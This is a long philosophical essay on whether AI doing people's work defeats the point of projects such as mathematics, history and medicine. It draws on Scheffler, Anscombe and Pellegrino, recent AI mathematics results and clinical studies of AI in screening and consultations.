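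Masny also disagrees with Knutzen about whether it matters how long a project takes. Knutzen thinks his own view gives history a shape, whereas a view that only adds up welfare implies that it would be just as good for all the good lives to happen at once. Masny compares a future in which billions of people complete science in fifty years with one in which equally many people, contributing just as much, take five thousand years. He thinks the two are about equally meaningful. In practice science takes a long time, but on Masny's account that doesn't make it more meaningful.

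Masny makes only a conditional claim. Knutzen could reply that collective meaning differs from individual meaning, but he would then have to explain why.

Masny doesn't discuss AI either, but his version would be harder for AI to satisfy than Knutzen's. In his fifty-year future, billions of people do the work. If AI systems did it while people watched, the answers would come just as fast, but in science humanity would be a kind of Blob. That seems right as an account of meaning. Nobody would say that a man had a meaningful life because his secretary did great things in his name. But this isn't a reason to keep AI out of cancer research, because patients don't want a cure in order to make human history more meaningful.

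### The people who made sacrifices

During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, several botanists starved to death while guarding a collection of seeds and tubers, much of which they could have eaten. They were saving it for future plant breeders. It's natural to think it would have been unfair to the botanists if humanity had decided a generation later to die out.

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that letting humanity end would wrong the people who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. They are replying to some philosophers who hold that nobody would be wronged if everyone agreed to let humanity end. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and loses ten years of life by doing so. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later.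 Most people would say that Jeff has wronged Michael, although Jeff never promised him anything.

Finneron-Burns criticized Kaczmarek and Beard's argument in 2021. According to their paper *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, she argues that people can't betray a trust they never agreed to accept, and nobody now alive made an agreement with the dead. If you give your neighbors a million dollars, hoping they'll pay for their children's college, and they renovate the kitchen instead, she thinks they haven't betrayed you. She also asks how much people would have to do before a past sacrifice counted as worthwhile. Finally, she objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume that creating people with good lives benefits those people, which their opponents may deny.

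Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbors do betray a trust, but may be justified because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. By trust they mean only an expectation that people will do what they ought to do. They see no need for a cutoff, because a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. On the last point, they admit they assume that creating people with good lives is good for those people, but they think most moral theories, including their opponents', are compatible with this. Their opponents reject the further claim that such benefits give anyone a duty to create people. Kaczmarek and Beard don't rely on that claim, because on their account the duty is to the dead.

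The open-ended duty is the weakest part of this reply. A donor's widow might reasonably resent Jeff's drinking, but it would be strange for her to also resent him for watching television when he could have been writing symphonies. Kaczmarek and Beard allow that no one has to make too great a sacrifice, which helps, but a generation that didn't want children might then say that having them would be too great a sacrifice.

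If the argument works, AI could certainly help discharge the debt. The botanists wanted people to have better crops, so if AI systems can breed better ones from the collection than people can, using AI makes the sacrifice more worthwhile. Refusing to use it might even be wrong. But even the best plant breeding would not serve the botanists' purpose if there were no people to eat the crops.

A scholar might instead make her sacrifice for a practice project, giving up a comfortable career so that people would go on studying Sanskrit grammar. Kaczmarek and Beard say that benefactors can expect later people to respond to moral reasons, and not merely to the benefactors' "wishes, dreams and hopes". So the scholar has no complaint just because nobody studies grammar in the way she hoped. She has one only if continued study would itself be a great good that her sacrifice made possible. An AI system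 that answered every question about Sanskrit would not settle whether continued study is such a good.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the Fields Medal-winning geometer William Thurston explained why he thought it was misleading to ask how mathematicians prove theorems, and better to ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics. One of his examples was the four-color theorem, that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and having a computer check them. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied, and Thurston thought this was mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it.

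As a young man, Thurston solved one problem after another about foliations, which divide a space into layers, somewhat like the pages of a book. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some were advising students to stay out because he was solving everything. He thought plenty of good questions remained, but outsiders found his papers hard to learn from, and he had not yet shared much of what he knew. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into lectures, notes and conversations, and many others joined him. This is one man's account of his own career, but it's unusual to have even one case in which the same person tried both approaches.

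In "Some Thoughts on Automation and Mathematical Research", Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, imagined a machine like AlphaZero that learned mathematics the way AlphaZero learned chess and could prove theorems across the whole field. He was interested in how it would affect mathematicians' values. Mathematicians tend to agree on which problems matter, partly because a problem seems important when good people have failed to solve it for fifty years. If a machine solves it in an afternoon, they lose one of their ways of deciding what to care about. Venkatesh therefore expected automation to change what mathematicians study as well as how quickly they get answers.

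### Seven hundred manuscripts

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and an Anthropic researcher had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their approach, and OpenAI denied having had any access to it.

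Three days later, Tao posted a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medalists had signed (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They pointed out that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had a new idea. Other mathematicians would study the idea, simplify it and connect it to older ones, until students could read it in a textbook. Solving problems was therefore only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. The medalists feared that companies racing to solve problems as a benchmark would produce answers faster than anyone could learn from them, and that the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians would break. More than 7,000 people had signed by the middle of the month.

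On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and kept the results it considered significant, so most of the problems apparently yielded nothing the company wanted to publish. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

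The model's claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Another is about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that the function's important zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's claimed proof is of the weaker statement that none has a real part above 7/8. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." A human who proved it could also be invited to give a lecture.

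Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that by mid-October about 300 of the results had formal versions that a computer can check. OpenAI had already retracted or corrected several papers. Researchers who spoke to The Verge had found explanations that made no sense and results that other people had already proved. OpenAI had helped assemble an independent group of mathematicians to advise it, but the group had not endorsed the findings, and OpenAI withheld the model's name and the prompts against the group's recommendation. Some of the headline results may not survive, but so many have passed a formal check that it would be unwise to assume none will.

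### Which parts can AI supply alone?

A mathematician might want any of several things from a long inquiry: a true theorem, a proof that a computer has checked, a proof that people understand, or a community of people who know what to ask next. The four-color theorem shows that it's possible to have some of these without the others. Appel and Haken had a proof in 1976, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a complete formal version that a computer had verified. Nobody has yet found a proof that a person could follow from start to finish without a computer, but graph theorists have kept asking new questions about coloring.

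AI can now prove theorems with very little help. People still posed OpenAI's 4,000 problems and chose which results to publish, but they didn't have to find the proofs. Having a proof may be all that matters to an engineer who only needs to know whether a formula is safe to use.

AI can also produce computer-checked proofs almost on its own. In Lean, the program that people used to check many of OpenAI's results, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a proof with a gap fails however persuasive it sounds. But somebody has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If a definition is slightly wrong, the computer may correctly verify a theorem that nobody cares about. Reading the statement is much easier than reading the proof, though, and AI systems can help check it.

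People have to do the understanding themselves, but AI can make it much easier. A system that patiently answers a graduate student's questions at any hour could be a better teacher than most authors, and a poor explanation in October 2026 is no evidence that AI will always explain badly. AI results can also give people something to think about. In May 2026 a model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof has already inspired further work, though OpenAI is not a neutral judge.

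In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that understanding matters less than the medalists think. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and the classification of finite simple groups, roughly a complete catalog of the basic forms of symmetry, fills more pages than any one person can absorb. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great ingenuity but which satellites now do for everyone.

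Longitude is a good example of a result project, since sailors wanted to know where they were. It is a poor model for somebody who wants to know why a theorem is true. The classification also supports the medalists more than Nguyen suggests. Some of the specialists who know the proof best already had the theorem but have spent decades rewriting the proof, partly so that younger mathematicians can learn it and succeed them before the people who understand it die.

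AI systems can produce new questions, some of which may be very good, but a mathematical community also needs people who find the questions interesting enough to spend years on them. Mathematicians usually get these people by giving students problems that are hard but not hopeless. A student can still learn from a problem that AI has solved, just as she learns from exercises, but she can't easily publish her solution, and departments hire people who publish.

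That isn't entirely the fault of AI companies. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have spent decades counting papers and citations. He says it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. Universities could decide to hire people who explain things well. More than thirty years earlier, Thurston had asked mathematicians to give more value to that skill.

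The community also depends on people telling each other what they are working on. Buckmaster told Business Insider that some young mathematicians now feared that they had contributed to OpenAI's results by using AI tools, and Tom's Hardware reports that such fears may make them less willing to talk about their research in public. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University thinks this could cause huge problems for the field. Correct theorems wouldn't make up for the loss of open discussion, because a mathematician who is afraid to describe a half-finished idea won't hear from others what is wrong with it.

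### The historian of the Bulgarian military

Scheffler imagined how scholars in the humanities might react if humanity were about to end. A historian of the Bulgarian military gives up his research, and a political philosopher loses interest in writing yet another article on John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Scheffler found it tempting to conclude from such reactions that the value of these projects depends more than people had realized on "their place in an ongoing human history."

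In a succession where people remain, human history continues, so the historian does not have that reason to stop. But suppose an AI system reads every relevant archive in Bulgarian, Turkish and Russian over a weekend and writes the book he had planned. Much of what he wanted to find out has definite answers, such as who ordered an attack and how many soldiers died in it, and an AI system can supply those just as it supplies theorems.

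Scholars have welcomed this kind of help. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 charred hundreds of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum, and most are too fragile to unroll. In 2023 and early 2024, three students used machine learning to read passages of Greek from scans of a scroll that was still rolled up. Classicists, who had wanted the text for centuries, were delighted to have it and now had more to debate.

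Historians have another reason to expect that they'll never finish, which the philosopher Arthur Danto explained in the 1960s. People describe past events in the light of later ones, so nobody could have said in 1618 that the Thirty Years' War had begun. When the Bulgarian army took the city of Adrianople, now Edirne, from the Ottomans in March 1913, no witness could have written that it had captured a city it would hold for about four months. Later wars and politics will give Bulgarians new questions about 1913, so no book can be the last one, whoever writes it. If people died out, AI systems might come closer to completing the history of the Bulgarian army, since nothing more would happen to Bulgarians, but there would be no Bulgarians to read it.

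Historians also have nothing like Lean. A computer can confirm that a quotation appears in a letter, but if a historian blames a defeat on a general's vanity, somebody has to read the letters and judge whether that is fair. So even a reader who only wants accurate history has a reason to want some human historians, at least until AI systems have earned much more trust.

The political philosopher's case is different again, because the people who would have to live by a principle of justice must decide for themselves whether to accept it. An AI system might settle what Rawls meant by the difference principle, but however good its arguments are, it can't be convinced on their behalf. They may not need another article about Rawls to decide, but they do need to be able to follow an argument about justice, and some of them will have learned how by writing articles that few people read.

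The contrast with mathematics is only partial. Mathematicians also keep finding new questions, and a historian may care only about getting the casualty figures right. Scheffler's historian might be glad to have an AI system read the Ottoman archives for him and still hope that a twenty-year-old in Sofia will read his book and disagree with it.

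## Is medicine a result to be reached or a practice to be kept up?

A doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera along a man's colon, finds a small growth called an adenoma, and removes it before it can turn into cancer. She is protecting his health and helping to reduce deaths from cancer. She is also looking after somebody who was frightened when he arrived, and doing a job that older doctors taught her. An AI system might be able to take over some of these things but not others.

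Scheffler's cancer researcher was easier to classify because she was looking for a cure. We have to decide what medicine is for before asking whether AI could take it over.

### One action, many descriptions

In *Intention*, the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) imagines a man pumping water into a house's supply to poison the people inside. He is moving his arm up and down, working a pump, filling the tank and poisoning the household. He may also be clicking out a rhythm and, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, making a funny shadow on the rock behind him. Anscombe thinks these are all descriptions of one action, which is intentional under some of them and not others.

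To find out which, she asks "Why?", in the sense that calls for his reason. He is moving his arm to pump water, and pumping water to fill the tank. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and gives the intention behind the previous description. But if someone asks why he is making a shadow and he says he didn't know he was, he isn't making it intentionally.

People can't settle what they intend just by announcing it or by telling themselves so. If the man knows about the poison but says he was only doing his job, that may be true, for example if he pumps water there every day and doesn't care what is in it.

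If we ask the doctor why she is moving the tube, she'll say that she is looking for growths to protect her patient. She may add that she wants fewer people to die of cancer. If she never mentions upholding her profession, she may be upholding it without intending to, as the man makes his shadow. A colleague who lets a trainee take the controls, although it makes the examination longer, probably does intend to uphold the profession.

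Anscombe was writing about particular actions, and nobody can ask medicine as a whole why it does things. But we can ask doctors, nurses and patients, and their answers may differ.

### Four descriptions of medicine

Suppose people describe medicine in four ways: as ending disease, restoring this patient's health, caring for the sick, and upholding a profession. The substitution test, which changes one part of a project at a time, gives different results for each:

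| Medicine described as | AI systems do the work | The work stops | Kind of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending disease | Succeeds | Succeeds once the disease is gone | Result project |
| Restoring this patient's health | Succeeds if she recovers | Succeeds once she is well | Result project |
| Caring for the sick | Succeeds if care means comfort, fails if it means another person's concern | Fails if anyone still needs care | Depends on what care means |
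| Upholding a profession | Fails | Fails | Practice project |

Like the smallpox campaign, medicine needs living people under all four descriptions, so a succession without people would defeat it under any of them.

Ending disease and restoring a patient's health are both result projects, but one can succeed while the other fails. A cure that arrives in five years would be a success for the people trying to end the disease, but it wouldn't help a patient who dies of it before then.

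Care is the hardest part of medicine to classify. A machine may be able to turn a patient in bed, control her pain and notice at 3 a.m. that her breathing has changed. If that is what she needs, it doesn't matter who provides it. But if she wants somebody to be sorry that she is ill, a machine that feels nothing can't provide that.

### Where do medicine's ends come from?

The American physician Edmund Pellegrino thought that people can't simply choose how to describe medicine, because its ends are part of what it is. Pellegrino (2005), in *The “Telos” of Medicine and the Good of the Patient*, derives them from the meeting between a sick person who needs help and a clinician who offers it. The immediate end of that meeting is a "right and good healing decision", which they reach and carry out together. Its further end is the good of the patient, which he divides into four levels, from lowest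 to highest:

1. Medical good, such as working organs and relief from pain.
2. The patient's own view of what is good for her, including how much risk and discomfort she will accept.
3. Her good as a human being, which includes respect for her dignity.
4. Her spiritual good, religious or not.

The higher levels take priority. A blood transfusion might do a Jehovah's Witness medical good, but Pellegrino thinks it could never be an act of healing, because it would violate what she holds most important. A doctor can also heal a dying patient who can't be cured, by relieving her suffering and helping her cope.

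Pellegrino confines this account to clinical medicine. Basic medical research aims at knowledge, preventive medicine at avoiding illness, and social medicine at a community's health. On his view, ending disease belongs mainly to these other branches, and the patient's good includes both having her health restored and being cared for.

In *Pellegrino, MacIntyre, and the internal morality of clinical medicine*, Symons (2019) shows that Pellegrino built on MacIntyre's account of a practice. That doesn't make medicine a project that needs human successors, because for Pellegrino the end of medicine is the patient's good, not the continuation of doctoring. If an AI system could serve that good at all four levels Pellegrino describes, his stated end would give no reason to prefer a human doctor.

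Pellegrino gives some reasons to doubt that it could. He thinks patient and physician are bound by solidarity as fellow human beings. He also requires physicians to have compassion, which includes *feeling* something of the patient's predicament. And because sick people are easy to exploit, he considers the professional's character their final safeguard. Patients of an AI system would need some other safeguard, and they may not trust the character of the company selling the system.

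A well-known objection is that important parts of medical ethics did not come from medicine. Arras (2001), in *A Method in Search of a Purpose*, points out that the duty to get informed consent came from law and liberal political philosophy, over the complaints of many physicians. He also thinks that reflecting on healing can't settle conflicts between medicine's own ends. For example, a doctor's duty to relieve suffering may support helping a patient die, while her commitment to healing seems to forbid it.

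Franklin Miller and Howard Brody agree that medicine has its own goals and duties, but think these develop through a continuing exchange between the profession and society. Arras, who finds this the most plausible version of the idea, gives the duty to treat as an example. In some past plagues, doctors left town with their rich patrons and abandoned everyone else. Modern societies came to see health care as something everyone needs and gave doctors a legal monopoly on providing it. In return, doctors largely accepted a duty to treat people with contagious diseases.

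History also makes it hard to limit medicine to healing. Christopher Boorse notes in *Goals of Medicine* that Hippocratic physicians accepted contraception that served no health purpose, and that nineteenth-century doctors gave women anesthesia for the normal pain of childbirth. The more recent *Value Promotion as a Goal of Medicine* distinguishes between calling something *the* goal of medicine and calling it *a* goal, and proposes that promoting patients' values is one goal, perhaps among many.

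If Miller and Brody are right, AI could change what medicine is for. Once machines diagnose most illnesses, doctors and the public might agree that human clinicians exist mainly to sit with people and help them decide what to do. Or they might agree that human clinicians are a luxury. Miller and Brody's account explains how either change could come about, but people would need standards from outside medicine to judge which was better. Pellegrino's account does provide a standard, which is whether the change serves the patient.

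### What AI can do for patients

AI can already do parts of a doctor's job, though the evidence is stronger for detecting disease than for making people healthier. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29 percent more cancers than standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. It also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

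*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that trials of AI in colonoscopy have consistently found that it helps doctors detect more adenomas, especially tiny ones. Doctors using it also removed 39 percent more hyperplastic polyps, whose removal may do nothing to prevent cancer. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* adds that nobody has yet confirmed a direct link between AI-assisted detection and fewer deaths. If the aim is fewer deaths from bowel cancer, detecting more adenomas is a promising sign, but it isn't the result itself.

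AI systems can also hold consultations. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers compared their system AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in text conversations with actors playing patients. Across 159 scenarios, AMIE diagnosed more accurately, specialist physicians rated it better on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. The actors weren't ill, and the doctors were at a disadvantage because they don't usually consult by text. Even so, the result suggests that machines can manage good bedside manner as well as the technical part of medicine.

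Real clinics are a tougher test. OpenAI, which was assessing its own product, and Penda Health studied 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI system that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the system made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better.

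People without medical training may have trouble using an AI system's medical knowledge. Researchers at Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. The AI models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Those consulting the models often left out important details that a good doctor would have asked about. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so AI consultations could still work, but the study is a reason to test them with ordinary people.

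### What patients want from a person

In December 2022, the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults, and 60 percent said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Thirty-eight percent expected this use of AI to improve health outcomes and 33 percent expected it to worsen them, but 57 percent thought it would harm the relationship between patients and providers. Many people evidently see that relationship as something other than a means to better health. Few respondents had used a capable AI system at the time, so their opinions may have changed.

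Researchers have run the same kind of label experiment on medical advice as on art. In 2024 Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people identical advice and varied its stated source. People rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, even if a doctor was involved too. The lower reliability ratings look like a judgment about results, and good evidence about AI could change that judgment.

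The lower empathy ratings may be harder to change. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received sympathetic AI-written replies. People found the replies more supportive if they believed a person had written them, mainly when the replies expressed shared feeling and care. Those looking for emotional engagement also consistently chose a human. The participants weren't hospital patients, but someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis probably wants emotional engagement too.

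If a patient wants a person to be with her, AI can't satisfy her by producing better words. She may still want AI to read her scan. If the choice is between an AI system tonight and a human doctor in five months, many people who prefer human doctors will sensibly take the AI system.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

If doctors use AI for everything it does well, they may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four colonoscopy centers. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before their centers introduced it with those they performed, also without AI, in the three months after.

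*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterward. That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or roughly one fewer patient in every 17. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

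Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that the finding surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study and suspects that overreliance on AI was partly to blame. But the study was observational, so the patients seen after AI was introduced may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and detection may have changed with the season or for another reason unrelated to AI. The Decoder notes that the study also involved only one AI system and highly experienced doctors, so it doesn't show what happens to beginners.

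A Norwegian trial did include beginners, and found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse after AI than before it.

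The trials may conflict less than they seem to. AI helps most with tiny growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out, so the trial could have missed doctors getting worse at spotting them. Six experienced doctors are also too few to rule out a modest decline. Skill loss in colonoscopy is a reasonable concern for now, but it has not been established.

Even if the Polish result is right, how much it matters depends on how we describe medicine. If we care only about patients' health, lost skill is a problem when the system breaks down or makes a mistake that nobody catches. A hospital might accept that risk if patients did better overall, and reduce it by having doctors work without AI on some days. Someone who wants to uphold the profession would see the loss as bad in itself, since young doctors would inherit less from the people who trained them.

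### Which description should come first?

We might choose among these descriptions by asking what the participants would count as failure, what they would regret if the disease vanished overnight, or what funders pay the institution to do.

The *failure rule* favors the patient's health. Suppose a hospital has devoted nurses, brilliant teaching and a proud history, but its patients die of infections they would have survived elsewhere. Its staff could not honestly say the hospital was succeeding. If patients are dying of something nobody can cure, their deaths don't count as a failure of medicine, but leaving them alone and in pain does. Care therefore becomes the measure of success when a cure is impossible, and it matters before then too. If people stayed healthy and no longer needed doctors, it would be odd to say medicine had failed because nobody was entering the profession.

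The *regret rule* shows what the failure rule misses. If all cancer disappeared tonight, an oncologist would be overjoyed for her patients. She might also miss her colleagues, the difficult cases, and being the person families turned to. These regrets would show that she also had a practice project, but not that the practice was the point of oncology. If she wanted cancer back so she could keep treating it, we'd think something had gone badly wrong with her.

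Disease vanishing overnight also differs from AI treating it. If AI succeeded human doctors, people would still fall ill, get frightened and need to decide whether another round of treatment was worth it. An oncologist who would happily retire if cancer disappeared might reasonably object to leaving her patients with machines. A better test of whether she values human care is to imagine that the disease remains and AI treats it successfully.

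The funding rule is a poor guide to what medicine is for. An essay on Consultant360 quotes Plato's question of whether a physician, in the precise sense, is a moneymaker or a healer of the sick. Insurers and governments mostly pay for treatments, and some systems pay doctors more for doing more of them, but the point of surgery isn't to perform as many operations as possible. Funding is a better guide to what will survive. Human diagnosticians could lose their pay as the magazine illustrators did, even if patients valued talking to them, so anyone who wants human care to continue should probably try to get it funded explicitly.

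When doctors and patients want different things, the failure rule should come first, because the patient has the most to lose. If AI gives patients better health, a doctor's wish to keep practicing isn't a good enough reason to withhold it. But medicine can still be more than a result to be reached. If patients also want a person to care for them, that counts under the failure rule too, and a hospital that cured them without providing such care would have done only part of its job.

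### Teaching and self-government

Pellegrino extends his account to teaching, which he thinks aims at the student's good, especially knowledge. By the failure rule, a school fails if its students don't learn, however much its teachers enjoy their work. An AI tutor could therefore replace a teacher without defeating that aim, though the student still has to do the learning, as with French. In an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some use GPT-4 while practicing math. Those students scored 48 percent higher in practice than students who never had it, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

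If everyone woke up tomorrow knowing algebra, math teachers might miss the moment when a confused child suddenly understands. That would show they valued teaching as well as its results. The funding rule is less helpful, because governments also pay schools to look after children while their parents work.

The funding rule gives the wrong answer for self-government. Taxpayers fund a town council to fix roads and collect trash, and an AI system might do both better. But if it also decided what to build and whom to tax, and residents couldn't overrule it, they would no longer govern themselves, however well the town was run. Under the failure rule, people who wanted to govern themselves would have failed, even if they had no complaints about the roads. Under the regret rule, residents would probably have mixed feelings, since many would be glad to stop attending planning meetings. They could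 let AI draft the plans and still make the decisions themselves, as they already do with human officials.

### Is the classification arbitrary?

The distinction may seem worthless if medicine changes from a result project to a practice project whenever somebody redescribes it. A hospital that wants to replace its doctors can say it produces health, and a doctors' union can say medicine is one human being caring for another. Each can then run the substitution test and get the answer it wanted.

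Anscombe faced a similar charge. She defended the Catholic position that married couples may avoid pregnancy by having sex only at infertile times but may not use contraception. She argued that the two are different kinds of act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner replied that she was choosing descriptions to get the conclusion she wanted, since couples who use the rhythm method also take steps to make sex infertile.

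Medicine, like the village choir, is best treated as several projects, which the test classifies separately. These are the attempt to end disease, millions of attempts to make a particular person well, and the effort to hand on a profession. AI can complete the attempt to end a disease but not a doctor's attempt to have human successors, however anyone describes these projects.

Anscombe's "Why?" also limits which descriptions count. A hospital may keep a nearby flower shop in business, but that isn't one of its projects unless somebody there is trying to do it. As with the choir, we can also look at what people do. If the doctors' union says it wants human care for patients, we can check whether it has ever campaigned for longer appointments or only for higher pay.

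Calling medicine a result or a practice doesn't settle which project should take priority when the two conflict. A health service that can afford either a better AI system or more nurses, but not both, still has to decide how much health to give up for human company, or the reverse.

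## Does present work lose its point if AI takes it over?

AI could lead both a brewer and a cancer researcher to wonder whether to carry on with their work. The brewer's last apprentice has just left, because factories run by AI systems make beer that nobody can tell from hers. The researcher has learned that an AI system will soon find the cure she has spent her career looking for. The brewer fears that no person will continue her work, while the researcher may have a dozen keen students, but AI will finish the work without them.

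The brewer's problem is older than AI, since crafts were already losing apprentices long before it. Scheffler's scenarios about the end of humanity are an extreme version of this problem, and philosophers have argued about those scenarios for more than a decade. Most of their arguments don't apply to the researcher's problem because it is too different.

### What depends on there being people later?

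Scheffler conjectured that people would lose confidence in many of their activities if they knew humanity was about to end. In his second lecture, Scheffler separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. The *attitudinal dependency thesis*: if people lost confidence that others would live on after them, many things that now matter to them would matter less.
2. The *evaluative dependency thesis*: those things are valuable only if others really will live on.
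3. The *justificatory dependency thesis*: people have good reason to treat those things as important only if others really will live on.

To show the difference, Scheffler imagines people in an infertile world who have lost interest in their work, and a drug that would make them believe, falsely, that humanity had a future. They would go back to work with enthusiasm, but he thinks nobody considering the drug would expect it to make the work valuable again. He then imagines an all-powerful being who offers either to restore humanity's future or to hand out the drug. Few people would think the two offers equally good, because people who took the drug would be wrong to care about their work as they used to.

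If the conjecture is true, it directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. It also suggests that people *accept* the other two, since they would see the loss of a future as a reason for caring less. But they could be mistaken, as Scheffler acknowledges. He also points out an exception to all three theses. People in an infertile world would still care a great deal about whether humanity had a future, since otherwise its end wouldn't upset them.

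The theses don't specify how long the future has to be. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own death. Most people aren't troubled by an end billions of years away, and Scheffler isn't sure they have a reason to treat the two cases differently. He suspects that they don't know how to think about such long periods. That may explain why they stay calm, but not whether they should. For a cancer cure, at least, there seems to be no minimum number of years. A cure that helps people for fifty years still does good, though less than one that helps them for five centuries.

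None of the three theses depends on who does the work, so they give nobody a reason to lose heart if people live on while AI systems do nearly everything. If the brewer loses heart, it is because her own tradition may end.

### Would people be right to lose heart?

Susan Wolf accepts that news of humanity's end would be unsettling at first. But according to a review of *Death and the Afterlife*, which contains Scheffler's lectures and Wolf's reply, she thinks people could and should go on trying to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Even if the world had only eighty years left, Alvy, the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, would have time to put it to use. Wolf's argument is most convincing about helping each other, because a sick neighbor needs soup whether or not anyone will be alive in a century. Scheffler also expects friendship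 to go on mattering, but he warns that it might suffer if both friends stopped caring about everything else, because friends need interests outside the friendship.

Harry Frankfurt objects that people value many things for their own sake. A painter could take enormous satisfaction in producing a marvelous picture even if nobody would be around to admire it for long. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, answers that valuing a thing doesn't guarantee any motivation to do the hard work of making it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will swallow the island soon after his death. Altshuler suspects that Frankfurt wouldn't write a reply to Scheffler there, because people usually get their satisfaction from producing work for an audience.

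The island example takes away Frankfurt's friends as well as posterity, though, so it may show only that he needs readers now. Altshuler sees this problem and suggests that work needs lasting approval to show that it was good and not just fashionable. That may be true of philosophers who worry about their reputations, but a painter whose twenty friends love her pictures could reasonably be satisfied with their approval.

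Travis Timmerman's objection is about what people ought to feel. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, he imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it or discuss it with anyone who wasn't there. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to value the sculpture less, because the same people will see it and enjoy it just as much as they would have otherwise.

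Timmerman accepts that cancer research would lose most of its value, but thinks new projects could restore the researcher's life to the total value she had reasonably expected it to have. She would have plenty to choose from, since most common jobs already serve people who are alive now, many people would need therapists, and money that now goes to distant goals could relieve extreme poverty. Scheffler has doubted that people would take up such projects, but Timmerman replies that his claim is about what they should do, not what they would do.

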